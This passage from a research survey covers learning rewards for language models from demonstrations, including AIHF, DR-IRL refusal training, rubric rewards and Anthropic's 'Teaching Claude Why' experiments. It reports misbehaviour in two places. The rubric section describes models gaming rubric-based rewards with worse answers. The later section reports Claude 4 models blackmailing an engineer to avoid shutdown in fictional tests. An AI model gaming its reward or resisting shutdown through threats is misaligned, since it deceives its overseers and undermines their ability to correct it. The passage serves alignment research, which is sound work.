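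The first experiments used Pythia, a family of small open models, and a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The demonstrations were 10,000 answers that raters had preferred. The table gives the 1-billion-parameter model's scores, which were assigned by a separate public reward model and averaged over three runs. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the language model on preference pairs without training a reward model first, and Direct AIHF adds demonstrations to DPO.

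| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Halving the number of comparisons lowered RLHF's score by about a fifth but barely lowered AIHF's, which fits the argument that demonstrations can make up for scarce preference data. AIHF also stayed closer to the fine-tuned model than RLHF did.

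The advantage was smaller on Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained it on 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 preference pairs and tested it on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. The starting model averaged 59.5%, DPO 63.2%, Direct AIHF 64.3% and AIHF 64.8%. Most of AIHF's advantage over DPO came from adding the demonstrations, and learning an explicit reward added only about half a point. The researchers lacked the hardware to run their standard algorithm at this size, so they used a variant of DPO for the policy updates.

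On a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, the reward model was 76.8% accurate on reasoning questions, compared with 69.2% for a model trained on preferences alone. It was slightly less accurate on both sets of chat questions and almost the same on safety.

Li and colleagues also tried AIHF on three simulated robots, where the demonstrations were better than any run in the preference data. RLHF started from a cloned policy and failed to improve on it, because RLHF learned its reward only from comparisons between weaker runs. AIHF did better than RLHF on all three robots, despite starting from a random policy. Joint training with the same algorithm therefore helped in both language modeling and robotics.

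### A reward for quality or for authorship?

A learner can also build a reward from demonstrations without any preferences. One way is to train a classifier, like GAIL's, to tell the example answers from the model's own and use its output as the reward. Sun and van der Schaar point out that this can go wrong when a person or a stronger model wrote the examples. The classifier may learn to recognise the writer's usual verbs or layout, and an answer can then earn a high reward by copying that style without being more helpful.

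Their solution is to fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's, without including the demonstrations in the classifier's training data. Both sets of answers come from closely related models, so differences in authorship matter less. The classifier should instead learn what improved during fine-tuning, and selecting for a higher score pushes further in that direction. T-REX used a similar idea to outperform its best demonstration. However, if fine-tuning also made the answers longer, the classifier could reward length.

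Sun and van der Schaar used 25,600 demonstrations from GPT-4 to teach GPT-2 to give harmless answers, and 42,700 to teach the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to give helpful ones. To test each reward, they generated several answers from the fine-tuned model, kept the one with the highest reward, and asked GPT-4 to compare it with an answer chosen in another way.

| Compared with | Harmless: wins / losses | Helpful: wins / losses |
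|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model's ordinary answer | 67.7% / 17.6% | 93.2% / 2.9% |
| The best answer under a reward learned from preferences | 42.2% / 22.7% | 31.8% / 38.3% |

The reward learned from demonstrations did better than the preference reward on harmlessness and somewhat worse on helpfulness, so demonstrations alone were roughly as useful as comparisons. However, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, which may favour answers in its own style. The experiment also used the reward only to select among answers. Training a policy against the reward would have given the model more opportunity to exploit errors in it.

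AIHF contrasts demonstrations with the model's own answers, so it too could reward answers for who appears to have written them. As in GAIL, the reward keeps changing, which protects against this because a superficial feature stops raising the reward once the policy has copied it.

### Learning when to refuse

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) use demonstrations to teach models to refuse harmful requests. They took 1,000 requests from each of seven categories, such as privacy, discrimination and physical harm, and had a language model write a short line of reasoning and a refusal for each. They then used IRL to fit a separate reward model to each category by contrasting these refusals with the current answers of the model being trained.

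The final stage uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each against the group's average. The full method, DR-IRL, multiplies this relative score by a weight for each prompt. The weight is larger when the model's answer differs more from the demonstrated refusal and when the reward model separates the two more clearly.

The table gives scores on StrongReject, which tests how well a model resists attempts to trick it into helping with harmful requests. A perfect score is 1.

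| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| GRPO with a standard reward | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GRPO with the IRL rewards | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| DR-IRL | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The IRL rewards added about 0.08 on both models. The weighting added 0.04 on Llama but 0.28 on Qwen, so most of DR-IRL's gain over GRPO on Qwen came from the weighting rather than from inferring a reward. Some of the 0.08 may also come from the training data rather than IRL, because the standard GRPO models learned from a different dataset, without the balanced set of refusals. Training one reward model for all seven categories instead of one per category lowered the Llama score slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92.

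DR-IRL did not make the models worse at other tasks. On school mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning lowered Llama's accuracy from 85.6% to 72.0%, while DR-IRL raised it to 88.1%. However, all the demonstrations are refusals, so they contain no example of a request that sounds dangerous but deserves an answer.

Cheng and colleagues also report that their reward models ranked the demonstrated refusal above the model's own reply 91.1% of the time. This is weak evidence that the reward is good, because in the robot studies of Tien and colleagues, reward models that predicted accurately often produced failed policies. The StrongReject scores are more convincing because they measure the trained model's behaviour.

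### Checkers and rubrics

For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace a learned reward. It compares the answer with a known solution, runs tests on the code or verifies each step of a formal proof. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that such checkers are useful only where a verifiable correct answer exists. They can also be incomplete. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still return wrong outputs for untested inputs.

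Rubrics extend this approach to open-ended questions. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, a language model judges whether the answer meets each one, and the training system combines the judgements into a single reward. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 3 points for listing the emergency signs, 2 for advising a call to a doctor and 1 for plain wording. An answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 4 out of 6. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that training with rubrics depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

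Expert examples can improve both the rubric and the judge. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes a system that fine-tunes one model on thousands of expert-written rubrics to write rubrics for new prompts. A second model, the judge, learns to apply them, first by copying experts' judgements and then through reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with the experts. The experts demonstrate how to grade an answer, and their demonstrations shape the reward that trains the final model.

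*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) instead builds a rubric of common errors from models' own reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this rubric did better in two domains than one trained with a judge that had no rubric. In mathematics it also beat a model trained on the standard reward for correct final answers. The rubric worked best with an added penalty for very short reasoning, probably because a model can otherwise avoid the listed errors by writing fewer steps.

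Models can also learn from demonstrations alone when a task has no checker. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), for example, trains models to reason from expert answers. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) is a more recent example of the rubric approach.

### Meeting the rubric with a worse answer

A model can exploit a rubric-based reward in two ways. The judge may credit an answer that doesn't meet a criterion, or the answer may meet every criterion and still be poor because the rubric left something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these cases. It trains a model with one judge and checks the results with a panel of judges from other model families. The exploitation rate measures how often the training judge gives credit that the panel would not.

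A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the base model's. Training had made the model better at meeting the rubric's criteria and apparently worse at whatever they omitted. The completion labels in the drawer experiment had the same weakness.

The study also proposes a way to detect when the model has stopped improving, even if its measured reward is still rising. The method uses the probabilities the model gives its own answers and needs no outside judge.

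*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, which seems to contradict these results. Both could be right if they involve different kinds of errors, since scattered mistakes tend to average out over many answers, while a model can learn to exploit a consistent mistake.

### Training on reasons instead of a reward

Written principles are the least exact specification in use, because their effect depends on how the model interprets them, whereas a temporal-logic formula has a fixed meaning. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does set. Anthropic's aim is for the models to act well in situations that no rule anticipated.

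Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several ways of teaching such principles. They were addressing a problem with Claude 4 models, which sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their main experiments train behaviour directly without inferring a reward, so they are evidence about how demonstrations and explanations generalise, not about IRL.

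The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations that resembled the tests and in which the AI always behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers to similar scenarios, using extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and trained on the answers without those instructions. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

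In a very different dataset, the AI only gives advice to a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about the same level as training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The quality of the answers was crucial, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

The two kinds of training differed most outside the original tests. In separate automated audits, the model trained on advice did best, while training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the blackmail test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

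This resembles the ambiguity between rewards X and Y. When an AI declines to blackmail an engineer, the refusal alone doesn't show whether it is following a general principle or avoiding one recognisable kind of trap. An explanation helps to tell these apart, as "stay away from the laptop" did for the robot. This is only an analogy, because nobody extracted a reward from these models to check which of the two they had learned.

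Documents that did not demonstrate the tested behaviour also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that these methods do not replace good rewards and would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

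Other evidence on generalisation is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model's stated reasons may therefore become a less reliable guide to what it has learned.

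Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found better generalisation. They had AI agents design training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the problems already had public benchmarks, so the result provides little evidence about failures that nobody has learned to measure. Together, the three sources suggest that generalisation depends heavily on the training method and that developers cannot assume it.

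### What changes when the output is text

Several of the most efficient robot methods have no direct equivalent for text. Palan and colleagues' method and the calculations of worst-case loss both relied on a short list of features, but the quality of an answer may depend on truth, tone, relevance, what the reader already knows and much else. Li and colleagues avoid the list by learning a neural-network reward, but then there is no practical way to describe every reward that fits the data or to prove that the learner has asked enough questions. Rubrics can partly replace the list, because an expert who cannot say what makes all texts good can often say what one answer should contain.

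Logical rules about the order of events don't need an automaton for a language model, because the model's state already includes everything written so far. Detecting those events is the difficult part. A program can easily check that an answer cites a source before giving a figure, but not that the answer never misleads the reader.

Changes in the environment matter less for a single answer, because adding a token always has the same effect, but they matter again when the model uses tools to act on files or websites. Most of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this gap largely explains the blackmail. Varied settings helped, as they did with the robots. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the training conversations, test performance improved faster, even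 though the tools weren't useful for the requests.
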